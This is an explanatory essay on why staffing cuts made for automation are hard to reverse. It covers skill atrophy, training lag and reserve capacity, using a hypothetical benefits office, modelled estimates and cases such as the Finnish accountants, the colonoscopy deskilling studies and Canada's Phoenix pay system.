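# Why staffing cuts made for automation are hard to reverse

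## What a staffing cut for automation removes, and what reversing it would mean

A staffing cut made for automation removes posts on the grounds that a computer system does, or will do, the work. Public agencies have made or planned such cuts among the officials who decide benefit claims, look for fraud or arrange social care, and private employers have made them in many kinds of office. When the system then fails, or a court or government stops it, the organisation needs people again and often cannot simply put them back. The best-known cases are Michigan, where the unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud, and Australia, where the Robodebt scheme raised debts against welfare recipients. People usually give five reasons for the difficulty: skills fade, replacements take years to train, the money has left the budget, manual procedures have lapsed, and the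 supplier controls the system. How much each reason explains depends on what "reversing" a cut means.

### Four meanings of reversal

Imagine a benefits office with 1,000 trained adjudicators, the officials who decide claims. Each decides 20 claims a week, so the office decides 20,000. The office installs software to decide most of them and cuts 400 posts. Two years later, a court finds that the software has been getting many claims wrong and orders the office to switch it off.

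If ordered to reverse its decision to automate, the office can do so in an afternoon, but that does not bring back the staff it cut. At the old pace, the 600 remaining adjudicators can decide 12,000 of the 20,000 claims that arrive each week, so the backlog grows by 8,000 a week.

Refilling the posts takes longer, perhaps some months, and brings the payroll back to 1,000 people. But the 400 recruits cannot yet decide claims alone, and somebody has to teach them. If 100 experienced adjudicators leave their own cases to supervise the recruits, the office decides 10,000 claims a week, fewer than before it hired anyone. Review capacity, the number of cases an organisation's people can decide properly in a given time without the automated system, can therefore fall even when every post is filled. It can also return while the posts stay empty, through overtime, contractors or retired adjudicators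 who agree to come back.

Headcount can grow faster than capacity. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), an economic model of how organisations maintain or lose people's ability to check work, gives an example from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 59.8% and the list of reviewers more than doubled. The number of area chairs, who weigh the reviewers' reports and help reach decisions, grew by only 31.9%. Each had 14.1 submissions to handle instead of 11.6, a bottleneck that counting reviewers would not have revealed.

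Even if the imaginary office gets back to 20,000 claims a week, it may still be unable to correct the software's mistakes. That requires human review, in which a person with the evidence, time, skill and authority to decide a case differently from the system examines it. An adjudicator can close an old case quickly but cannot overturn the software's finding if the file contains only a risk score, or if the manual says to treat the finding as correct until the claimant disproves it.

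*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), a paper on what remains in an institution after it withdraws an AI system, distinguishes two of these failures by asking whether staff could do the old task competently today without the system, which tests for lost capability, and whether the workflow still presupposes the system's output, which tests for leftover procedure. An office can pass one test and fail the other. The paper is stronger on concepts than on evidence, and it acknowledges that no public account shows how Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool affected the company's later hiring practice or its recruiters' judgment. Its Dutch example is better documented. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud from 2013 to 2019, and a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. In 2021, with the algorithm no longer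 in use, redress payments had still reached fewer than half of the recognised victims. Frimpong's account of the case does not involve staffing cuts, so it shows only that the harm from a system's decisions can remain unrepaired long after the system ends.

### Cuts made for automation and cuts explained by it

The office in the example cut posts because software had taken over the work. Cuts made for other reasons would have had different consequences. If claims had fallen from 20,000 to 12,000 a week, the 600 remaining adjudicators could decide them all by hand, and the court's order would cause no backlog. If the ministry had reduced the office's grant and a manager had merely mentioned AI in the press release, the posts would stay empty after the order for lack of money, with or without software. If the office had cut posts hoping for software that never worked, the remaining staff would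 have kept deciding claims by hand and kept their skills, and the office might have recovered quickly once it rehired.

Counting budget cuts as automation cuts makes automation cuts look harder to reverse than they are, while counting premature cuts makes them look easier to reverse.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a staffing cut was made for automation. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers named AI for 55,000 of the 1.2 million cuts in 2025, or 4.5%, according to Fortune (2026). The share has since grown. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, and attributed 28% of them, roughly 21,000, to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). But these are stated reasons, and employers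 have reason to cite technology rather than falling sales. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?* cites the research firm Forrester, which found that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs had no mature application ready to fill the roles. It also cites a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 60% said they had cut headcount in anticipation of AI efficiencies. Researchers interviewed for CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear* describe many of the cuts as moving money from one part of a business to another, which leaves open whether software can do the departed workers' jobs. A Yale Budget Lab analysis, reported by The Irish Times (2026), could not directly link rising layoffs in the US information sector to AI.

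Governments also have mixed motives for cutting staff. The Dutch cabinet announced in October 2026 that it would remove an estimated 25,000 central government posts, saving €900 million in 2027 and €3.5 billion a year from 2035. It set this savings target before its goals for using AI, which it will set in the first quarter of 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Dutch government jobs*). New Zealand intends to cut about 8,700 posts, 14% of its public service, by mid-2029. The finance minister pointed to the historical ratio of public servants to population (Global Government Forum, 2026, *New Zealand government announces plan to cut nearly 9,000 public service jobs*), while Allen, Boston and Macaulay (2026), in *The push for a smaller public service*, interpret the plan as a bet that AI can offset the losses.

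Smaller cases are no clearer. *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (Eichler, 2026) reports that an AI tool "could help replace" the posts at an English council, not that the tool already does the work. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs denied outright in July 2026 that AI would replace the people who process veterans' claims, even as Democratic legislators worried about staffing levels. The most useful evidence therefore comes from organisations where a working system had demonstrably taken over the tasks of the people who left.

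### What "hard" means

The reversal of a staffing cut can be judged by four measures. The first is time, from the order to switch off the automated system until the office can again decide claims as fast as they arrive; clearing the backlog takes longer. The second is cost, which covers everything the office pays beyond its old wage bill: recruitment, trainers, salaries for people who cannot yet work alone, overtime, and compensation for delay. The third is the share of wrong determinations (formal decisions in individual cases) that the restored reviewers catch. The fourth is how many correct determinations they overturn, which must also be counted because, as Gan and Gan point out, reviewers who rejected everything would appear to have perfect detection.

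The remaining measure is how much faster cutting is than rebuilding. If 400 people work out their notice in three months and rebuilding takes eighteen months, cutting is six times as fast. Slow rebuilding would do much less damage if cutting were equally slow, because managers could then see the software fail while most of their staff were still employed.

A staffing cut may last because reversing it would raise costs, even if reversing it would be easy. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how organisations divide tasks between people and AI. In the model, once an AI agent costs less than a person after allowing for risk, and the person's cost stays fixed, a cost-minimising organisation never gives the task back to a person, even when switching costs are negligible. That could change if something else did, such as the AI's risk or the regulations.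 Evidence that cuts are hard to reverse therefore has to come from organisations that wanted their staff back, or that courts or governments required to take them back.

Some evidence also suggests that posts return readily. In The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026), Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, observes that hiring increased after earlier cuts to the Dutch civil service. Its headcount rose by 41% between 2018 and 2025, and Stan notes that earlier cabinets had pledged to reduce it. But Blom is referring to overall headcount, and a larger civil service may still lack the particular reviewers it once had.

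### The argument and its premises

The claim that these cuts are hard to reverse rests on four premises.

1. Automated systems sometimes fail, or organisations withdraw them.
2. People must then do the work.
3. The cut removed what those people need to do it.
4. Rebuilding takes longer than the harm can wait.

Failures and withdrawals of automated systems are well documented. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Thirty-one were already in use, and 12 of the 61 concerned welfare and benefits. Legal action contributed to 19 cancellations. The list, which includes the Michigan and Robodebt systems, cannot be used to work out how often withdrawal happens, because most governments kept no register of the systems they ran. The search also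 ended in 2020, before the current generation of AI.

Gan and Gan observe that an organisation may need few or no people in reserve if it can delay the decision safely, suspend the service, rely on a second automated check or borrow experts from elsewhere. A benefits office can stop making fraud accusations without anyone going hungry, but it has to keep deciding new claims. It could accept more false alarms for a while, which in the model raises one organisation's detection of errors at the start of an outage from 21.5% to 50.6%. In a benefits office, though, a false alarm may be a valid claim that somebody is waiting on.

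Most of the five mechanisms bear on the premise that the cut removed something necessary.

- Skill atrophy, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, supports this premise because it affects even the adjudicators who kept their jobs.
- The lapse of the manual fallback, meaning the procedures, records, forms and legal authority for working without the system, supports it because skilled people cannot decide cases with no lawful way of doing so.
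- Vendor dependence, where an organisation cannot change, leave or replace a system without the company that supplies it, supports it where that company holds the records or controls the workflow that reviewers need.
- The budget baseline, the level of spending from which officials calculate next year's budget, supports it because wages for the 400 lost posts now count as new money.
- Training lag, the time between hiring a person and that person deciding cases competently alone, supports the premise that rebuilding takes too long.

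None of the five is evidence that systems fail or that people must step in when they do. If a service can safely pause, all five may be real but matter very little.

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that firms that cut staff may keep up their output while losing the capacity to recover, so ordinary performance figures would not show the loss.

Gan and Gan write that "a promise to retrain is not a reserve", and they use simple arithmetic to show the effect of training delays. Suppose an organisation needs a capability of 1 throughout an outage, loses 10% of what it has each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods have passed. If it starts at 1, its capability falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729. To have at least 1 at each of the four decisions before new training takes effect, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372. In general, the starting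 stock must be the required capability divided by *q* to the power *L* − 1, where *q* is the share that survives each period and *L* is the number of periods before new training takes effect.

On those figures, the imaginary office would need the equivalent of 1,372 adjudicators on the day of the court's order. It has 600, and by the fourth period it would have the equivalent of 437. The rate of loss is hypothetical, and deciding claims by hand again may keep skills up, so the office might need fewer adjudicators. But people can still resign or retire while recruits are learning.

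### Whether the cut may have been right anyway

Even if every premise holds, a cut that is costly to reverse may still have been a good decision, just as selling a spare building can be sensible even if buying it back would be expensive. If the software saves 400 salaries a year and makes fewer mistakes than the adjudicators did, those gains might outweigh one bad year of backlog.

Gan and Gan's simulation quantifies this objection. It compares organisations whose automated checkers differ in quality and which each choose how much human practice and training to pay for. While the checkers work, the organisation with the best one catches 99.3% of errors, against 86.8% for the organisation with the weakest, and it sensibly stops paying for practice. When its checker first fails, its people catch 21.5% of errors, against 75.0% in the organisation with the weakest checker. After ten periods of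 rebuilding, the gap narrows to about six points. Over a long history of working and failing, the organisation with the best checker misses fewer errors (8.8% against 15.0%) and has a lower total cost, including harm from errors.

That result assumes that the organisation bears all the harm its errors cause. A benefits office, for example, does not pay the rent a claimant misses after being wrongly refused, unless a court orders it to. When the simulated organisation with the middling checker bears only 30% of the harm, it invests less in its people, and they catch 23% of errors at the start of an outage instead of 50%.

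An organisation can cut some posts and still keep a reserve of trained people and practised procedures, beyond its daily needs, in case the system fails. In the simulation, guaranteeing that people could catch at least half of all errors in any outage adds about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the best checker. Whether a real office should have paid for a similar reserve depends on how often its system was likely to fail, how long recovery would take, and who would bear the losses in the meantime.

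## Skill loss among the staff who remain

After cutting 400 posts, the imaginary benefits office still has 600 adjudicators. The calculations so far are based on each of them deciding 20 claims a week as well as ever. But if the software has decided most claims for two years, the 600 have had little practice, and some may have lost part of the skill the office kept them for.

### What counts as skill atrophy

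Skill atrophy affects only people who could once do the work well. Other problems can be confused with it because they also lead people to miss the software's mistakes. Some adjudicators are able to find a mistake but accept the software's answer anyway, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Some have the skill but have lost track of the case, perhaps because the software gathered the evidence and they have not read the file. Others joined after the software arrived and never learned to decide a claim without it.

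Gan and Gan distinguish skill atrophy from deference and lost awareness, and model only atrophy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) finds all four problems among people who supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Some users approve so many of an agent's requests that they stop paying close attention, and people who rely on an agent while learning a task may never acquire the basic skills.

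The office could tell these problems apart by giving its adjudicators old claims to decide, with the full file, plenty of time and no software. Those who had merely deferred to the software or had not read the file should do well, while those whose skills had atrophied should do worse than they did two years earlier. Newer staff would have no earlier results for comparison.

How long a reversal takes depends on why staff struggle to work without the software. Adjudicators who deferred to it can no longer do so once the office switches it off, and those who lost track of a case can catch up by reading the file. Adjudicators whose skills have atrophied have to relearn the work, and those who never learned it need full training.

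### How automation removes practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, gives the classic account of skill atrophy. It begins with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which usually include taking over when something goes wrong.

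Taking over from an automated system requires skills that operators used to maintain through routine work. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argues that experienced operators may lose this skill after a long period of watching a machine do the work.

Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, because without practical exercises people understand little of it and soon forget it.

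Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over doesn't have time to do this.

Skill loss is more serious because operators take over when conditions are abnormal, which takes more skill than usual. The problem can stay hidden for a generation. In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which their successors could not be expected to have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

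If Bainbridge's argument holds for the benefits office, adjudicators there learn to recognise unusual claims by deciding hundreds of ordinary ones. But Bainbridge based the argument on what psychologists and engineers knew about skill, and did not measure how much skill operators lost or how quickly.

### An accounting firm that went back to manual work

The fullest account of what happens when an office gives up its automation is about a Finnish accounting firm. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues first described the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), then returned to it with more interviews in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023).

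The firm has nearly 1,000 employees, and its services include accounting for other companies. One task is to work out how much value a client's buildings, machines and vehicles lose each year. Finnish rules allow a company to record one figure in its own accounts and another for tax, and the accountant has to keep track of the difference. If nobody adjusts for the difference, it grows over the years and becomes hard to trace. The law and the tax office offer little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly by doing the work.

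According to the later paper, specialised software did most of this accounting for seven years from 2008. (The earlier paper gives the period as more than a decade.) An accountant entered an item's price and the method of depreciation. The software then calculated the figures, filled in a copy of the tax form and drafted answers to questions that the tax office might ask. One accountant with 15 years at the firm recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all". The accountants stopped checking the reports, although they remained legally responsible for them.

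The firm had taken some precautions. The software could show explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at them. One accountant, the software's designated expert user, attended outside courses and taught the others. Managers encouraged the rest to attend courses but did not require it, and they never tested what anyone knew. Another accountant remembered not paying attention during the internal training, since the software would apply any new rule anyway.

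In 2015 the managers replaced the software, although it was working well, because they wanted one standard system across the company. The new system had no functions for this task, so the accountants had to do it in spreadsheets. The expert user disliked the decision and soon left.

The accountants who stayed had forgotten how to do parts of the work, and some no longer knew what the work included. When they asked for features in the new system, they could not list everything they needed because they did not know everything the old one did. The old software had allocated the depreciation differences automatically. The new system did not, and nobody did it by hand. According to one accountant, the people planning the new system had left this feature out as a "luxury feature", not realising what it was.

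The firm discovered the mistake when balance sheets did not match and the tax agency and clients began asking why. According to the 2023 paper, these questions came some months after the change. In the 2018 paper, an accountant says it took a year to notice, and the firm had made no allocations for two years. The firm called in consultants from the old software's supplier, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

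The accountants then relearned the work by studying tax law and the old software's manual. They could still open old client records in the software, and they copied its forms into spreadsheets to work out how it had calculated its figures. They also solved example cases in workshops, wrote manuals for one another and took chamber of commerce courses, which the managers now made compulsory. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report a clear upward trend in skill by mid-2017, about two years after the change, though not a full recovery. Those two years include the time before anyone noticed the missing allocations, so the relearning may have taken less time.

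The firm had advantages that an agency might lack after a staffing cut. Most of the affected accountants still worked there, the head of their unit knew the work well, the old records were available and the supplier was willing to help. Even so, the firm sent clients wrong figures before anyone realised skills were missing.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute the loss to two habits that reinforced each other. The software was so reliable that the accountants had little reason to check its work, and their understanding declined as they checked less. Managers saw good results and had little reason to enforce training. Neither group saw any sign of a problem until the software was gone.

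The evidence is limited. The researchers interviewed 16 people, but only four had lost skills, and those four described it from memory. Nobody had tested them before or after. One accountant in the 2018 study had never done the task without the software, so her difficulty was not a loss of skill. The researchers came across the case by chance during broader research on automation, and they would have had no case to report if the accountants had coped easily.

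### How quickly skills fade, and which ones

How often doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, during colonoscopies provides a measurement that the accounting case lacks. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. Because the centres then used AI only on randomly chosen days, the study could compare colonoscopies done without it in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

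Before AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients (226 of 795). Afterwards they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

It is less clear that the doctors had lost any skill, because they still did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, only 18% fewer than in the first. That small reduction, over three months, seems unlikely to have undone an average of 27.6 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. That would be a change in attention, which might recover much faster than lost skill.

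The mix of patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, although the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. In trials, AI usually raises the rate. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less attentive both with and without AI.

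The centres that started with the highest rates also had the largest falls. This may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to move back towards the average. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, saw several reasons to be cautious about attributing the falls to AI alone.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, suggest that doctors may redirect their effort when a tool takes over part of a task. They might spend less time scanning for growths and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do next. In reply, the study's authors said that they had designed it to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

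Other research has not found the same fall. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed AI in half its examination rooms, and the detection rate without AI did not decline. The doctors may have stayed in practice because half the rooms still had no AI. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. Another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched for direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI and found only the Polish study.

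In a simulator study by Casner and colleagues (2014), cited by Gan and Gan, airline pilots who relied on automation had kept their physical control of the aircraft better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected control skills to deteriorate too. It agrees with Arthur and colleagues (1998), who found that unused skills decay faster when a task depends on thinking or accuracy than when it is physical.

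Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. According to Gan and Gan, recent practice was a better predictor of how well the pilots flew than total experience or time since flight school. This suggests that a long career is a poor substitute for recent practice, although pilots who fly well may also choose to fly by hand more often. The result concerns manual flying, so it is not evidence that thinking skills fade faster than manual ones.

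### Whether adjudicators would lose skills in the same way

Deciding a benefit claim is almost entirely mental work, so the research on pilots suggests that adjudicators' skills would be vulnerable to loss. The accountants are a closer comparison than the pilots or doctors because, like adjudicators, they apply complicated rules that change often, and their mistakes may not surface for months.

Studies of similar office work offer some evidence of skill loss. A 2018 paper by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cites research suggesting that heavy reliance on decision aids can erode the skills of even very experienced auditors, and a study that found similar effects in insolvency work. But it also cites a study in which employees who used company-wide planning software lost no skills, and another in which such employees came to know less about the task but more about the system.

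None of this research tested adjudicators before and after software took over their cases, so the claim that they would lose their skills is an inference from other trades. The loss could be milder for adjudicators because they can usually look up a forgotten rule or ask a colleague, while a pilot may have seconds to act. Lost skill might then make adjudicators slower without making many more of their decisions wrong. The loss could also be worse, because an adjudicator who wrongly refuses a claim may never find out unless the claimant appeals. With so little feedback, adjudicators could lose skill without noticing and be slow to regain it.

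Skill loss also depends heavily on which cases the software takes. If it settles the straightforward claims and passes on the difficult ones, the 600 adjudicators will get more practice at difficult claims and may become better at them. But they would see fewer ordinary claims and could lose their sense of what a normal one looks like. If the software decides every claim and the adjudicators only approve its decisions, they will get almost no practice in deciding. After a shutdown, an office where adjudicators had only approved decisions would probably have much less review capacity than one where they had decided the difficult claims, even though both employed 600 adjudicators.

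### Keeping skills up through required practice

An organisation can try to prevent skill loss by making people practise. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impractical, train on a simulator.

US rules already require recent practice from nuclear reactor operators and airline pilots, as Gan and Gan describe. To keep an active licence, a reactor operator must do the job for at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in every calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take a practical test every year and rehearse specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. To serve on a type of aircraft, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type within the previous 90 days.

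If the benefits office copied the reactor rule, each adjudicator would spend at least 56 hours a quarter deciding claims without the software, or at least 28 claims at a rate of 20 per 40-hour week. This would take about 11% of the adjudicators' time, equivalent to roughly 65 of the 600 working full time, although they would be deciding real claims while they practised. Regulators set the 56 hours for reactors, and benefit claims might require more or less practice.

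Counting practice is also easier than checking whether it works. Three landings in 90 days may keep a pilot in practice at landing but do little for the thinking skills that faded in Casner's study. The reactor rules are stronger in this respect because operators have to pass a test as well as work the required hours.

People can stop practising a skill when nobody checks whether they do. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, noted an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in normal operations and training. According to Gan and Gan, a 2016 audit by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the regulator had no process to ensure that pilots who used automation stayed proficient in manual flight, and could not easily find out how often they flew manually. The accounting firm had made a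 similar mistake when it encouraged its staff to attend courses without checking what they learned.

van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and that they record doctors' performance with and without it separately. A benefits office could do the same with old claims whose correct outcome it already knows, and adjudicators would learn of their mistakes at once instead of waiting for an appeal. Exercises of this kind can work well: Gan and Gan cite a 2011 study in which medical students and doctors learned specific skills better through deliberate practice on simulators than through traditional clinical training. But old claims contain only problems that the office has already met. Bainbridge made the same point about simulators, which cannot reproduce an unknown fault, and concluded that training should teach operators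 general ways of solving problems rather than set responses to particular faults.

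## The years needed to train replacements

Regular practice might keep the 600 remaining adjudicators competent, but the imaginary benefits office would still be 400 people short. It could advertise the vacant posts within weeks. New hires would need far longer to train before they could decide claims alone, which would limit how fast the office could recover.

### What a recruit still lacks

Recruits start by learning the rules, usually in a classroom. The office can expand this part of the training quickly, because one teacher can explain the rules to 30 people almost as easily as to 10.

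Supervised casework is harder to expand. A recruit decides a real claim, and an experienced adjudicator then reads the same file, checks the decision and explains what the recruit missed. Twice as many recruits need twice as much of the experienced adjudicators' time. Recruits also have to wait for the right cases to arrive, and they can't get much practice in a month at a kind of claim that turns up only a few times a year.

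Where the law reserves determinations to authorised officials, a recruit may also need somebody else to sign their decisions. An office with a backlog could authorise recruits early so that more people can sign, but this wouldn't make the recruits more skilled.

Some of the necessary knowledge exists only in colleagues' heads, such as which employers keep unreliable records or how the appeal tribunal reads a vague regulation. The Finnish accountants learned their work mostly by doing it because the official guidance was thin. When 400 adjudicators leave together, their replacements have fewer people to ask.

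The supervisors have to come from the people still deciding claims, one for every four recruits in the earlier example. The office is therefore least able to spare them when it has the most recruits to train.

### Eight years to replace 400 people

Suppose the office takes on 150 recruits at the start of each year, all of them finish a two-year training, and 10% of trained adjudicators leave each year. No recruits are ready at the end of the first year, so the number of trained staff falls from 600 to 540. By the end of the second year, another 54 have left and the first 150 recruits have qualified, which brings the total to 636. Repeating the calculation for each later year gives 722, 800, 870, 933, 990 and, at the end of the eighth year, 1,041.

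If the 400 dismissed adjudicators worked three months' notice, rebuilding the staff takes 32 times as long as cutting it did. Counting each year's staff at its year-end level, the office builds up a backlog of about 1.6 million undecided claims over the first seven years, roughly as many as it receives in a year and a half.

These figures are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on some of them. The table changes one at a time.

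| Assumption changed | Trained staff after four years | Years until the office has 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 8 |
| Training takes one year | 910 | 6 |
| Training takes three years | 679 | 9 |
| 5% of trained staff leave each year | 917 | 5 |
| 15% leave each year | 699 | Never |
| 250 recruits a year | 1,071 | 4 |
| 100 recruits a year | 665 | Never |
| One recruit in five drops out | 719 | 13 |
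| The original cut was 200 posts | 931 | 6 |

Halving the length of training saves two years, while raising the yearly intake from 150 to 250 saves four. Retention matters just as much. An office that trains 150 people a year but loses 15% of its staff would stop growing before it reached 1,000, because at that size it would lose as many people as it trains. An intake of 100 would also be too low. That was just enough to replace the people who left when the office had 1,000 adjudicators, so managers who resumed their old rate of hiring would approach that number without ever reaching it.

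The calculation leaves out the supervisors. From the second year, 75 adjudicators are needed to supervise the 300 recruits in training, which delays full recovery to the ninth year. But recruits in their second year can decide some claims. If each of these 150 recruits handles half the normal number, together they do the work of 75 adjudicators and make up the loss.

The office could recover in two years if it were willing to decide far fewer claims in the meantime. Only 486 of its 600 adjudicators would remain by then, so it would need to hire 514 recruits at once, and all of them would have to qualify. Supervising them would take about 129 adjudicators. The other 471 could at first decide about 9,400 of the 20,000 claims that arrive each week, and fewer as people left. If there were no recruits to supervise, all 600 adjudicators could start by deciding 12,000 claims a week. A slow recovery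 is therefore partly a choice to protect the people whose claims are waiting now.

### How many trained people to hold in advance

An office could avoid the shortfall altogether if it had enough trained people on the day the software failed. By Gan and Gan's rule, that number grows with the training lag. If the periods are years and only departures count as losses, an office that needs 1,000 adjudicators and takes two years to train them must start with 1,000 ÷ 0.9, or about 1,111. If training takes three years, it must start with 1,000 ÷ 0.9², or about 1,235, and if training takes four years, about 1,372.

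Few managers would employ 111 adjudicators beyond what the work requires. Gan and Gan allow a cheaper way to meet the requirement, which is to count people already in training who will qualify before the newest recruits do. Suppose the office had kept hiring its usual 100 recruits a year. One year after the failure, 900 of its original 1,000 adjudicators would remain and 100 recruits would qualify, so it would need no extra staff. An office that stops recruiting once its software works well loses this protection, even if it dismisses nobody.

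Gan and Gan suggest finding the lag by measuring how long trainees take to become competent. This somewhat overstates the number of people needed, since trainees can contribute before then. Fewer people are also needed if the software is back before the training ends, because the office then has to cover only the time it was off.

Whether to start training after a failure depends on how long failures last. Gan and Gan compare two patterns in which the automated checker is down a fifth of the time. When failures are independent from one period to the next, a first unit of human capability is worth 2.46 in their model, whether or not the checker is working. When failures tend to persist, the same unit is worth 4.38 during a failure and 1.98 while the checker works. Recruits hired during a brief failure would finish training too late to help, but even slow training is worthwhile after a permanent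 shutdown, such as the one the court ordered at the benefits office.

### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Canada's federal government cut specialist pay adviser jobs because it expected new software to let fewer people do the work, and then had to hire again. Pay advisers process changes to public servants' pay and correct errors. They apply complicated rules to individual cases, although they don't weigh claimants' evidence or decide whether somebody committed fraud, as adjudicators do. The new software had to handle more than 80,000 pay rules, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017).

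The government began the project in 2009 to replace a 40-year-old pay system with software called Phoenix and to move the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a single centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. A review it commissioned, Goss Gilroy Inc.'s *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, describes the old system as failing and turnover among advisers as above average.

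Between May 2012 and early 2016, the government eliminated about 1,200 adviser posts in those departments and created 550 posts in Miramichi, 460 of them for advisers. It expected to save about C$70 million a year starting in 2016–17, mainly because each adviser would handle more files, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). Staff received notices in January 2012, September 2012 and October 2014, according to testimony on openparliament.ca. By January 2015, about 1,400 advisers had been told the change would affect their work, and the centre had hired close to 500.

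Many experienced advisers did not move to Miramichi, so the centre relied heavily on people new to the job. Advisers had reportedly trained for 18 to 24 months under the old arrangements, while some of the new ones started work after a few days.

The clearest evidence of a training lag predates the launch of Phoenix. Advisers in the departments had each handled 184 employees' files on average. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, expected each adviser at the Miramichi centre to handle 200, and 400 once Phoenix was running. In July 2015, six months after the centre finished hiring, its advisers could handle only about 150 each. They had 92,000 files but could handle only about 69,000. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada attributed this largely to a lack of training and experience. Phoenix cannot have caused the drop, because the advisers were still using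 the old system. The department nevertheless sent the centre another 92,000 files and kept its target of 400 per adviser.

Phoenix went live in February and April 2016. To stay within budget, the project's executives had removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including processing retroactive pay, and cancelled the pilot. Outstanding pay requests at the centre rose from 95,600 just before the launch to 494,500 in June 2017. By then Phoenix had paid many public servants too much or too little, and uncorrected errors totalled more than C$520 million.

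The department responded by adding 90 advisers in Miramichi, 315 in new offices around the country and 65 to deal with new collective agreements. It also trained 32 employees to work evening shifts as advisers and 72 people to process pay within their own departments. Including planned hires and staff moved from other duties, the government was adding close to 1,400 people, more than the 1,200 posts it had cut. Yet by June 2017, the centre had processed more requests than it received in only two of the months since the launch.

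Canada cut advisers' posts before the software could do their work. The cut was hard to reverse because many of the experienced advisers had left, and the new ones were learning the job while the queue grew. Advisers who answered the auditors' survey reported too little training and a very high workload.

Their inexperience was only part of the problem. Phoenix also slowed the work, so returning to the old number of advisers could not restore the old output. About a quarter of outstanding requests concerned acting pay, which employees earn while temporarily doing a superior's job. Even after the department added a function to process acting pay automatically, 40% of these requests needed some manual work. Advisers also could not use parts of Phoenix for about five of every ten working days, because entering data while it calculated pay caused errors.

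Another 55 departments and agencies had kept their own advisers, about 800 in all. A comparison with them might have separated the effects of the cut from those of the software, but the Office of the Auditor General of Canada had no figures for their outstanding requests. It found that the share of employees with pay errors across all departments rose from 30% in April 2016 to 51% a year later. It also described a similar failure at Queensland Health in Australia, which launched a faulty payroll system in 2010. Queensland Health needed more than 1,000 staff and contractors and over C$1.2 billion to recover, and was still dealing with the consequences in 2017. The office mentioned no earlier staffing cut there, so bad payroll software alone may be enough to cause years of trouble.

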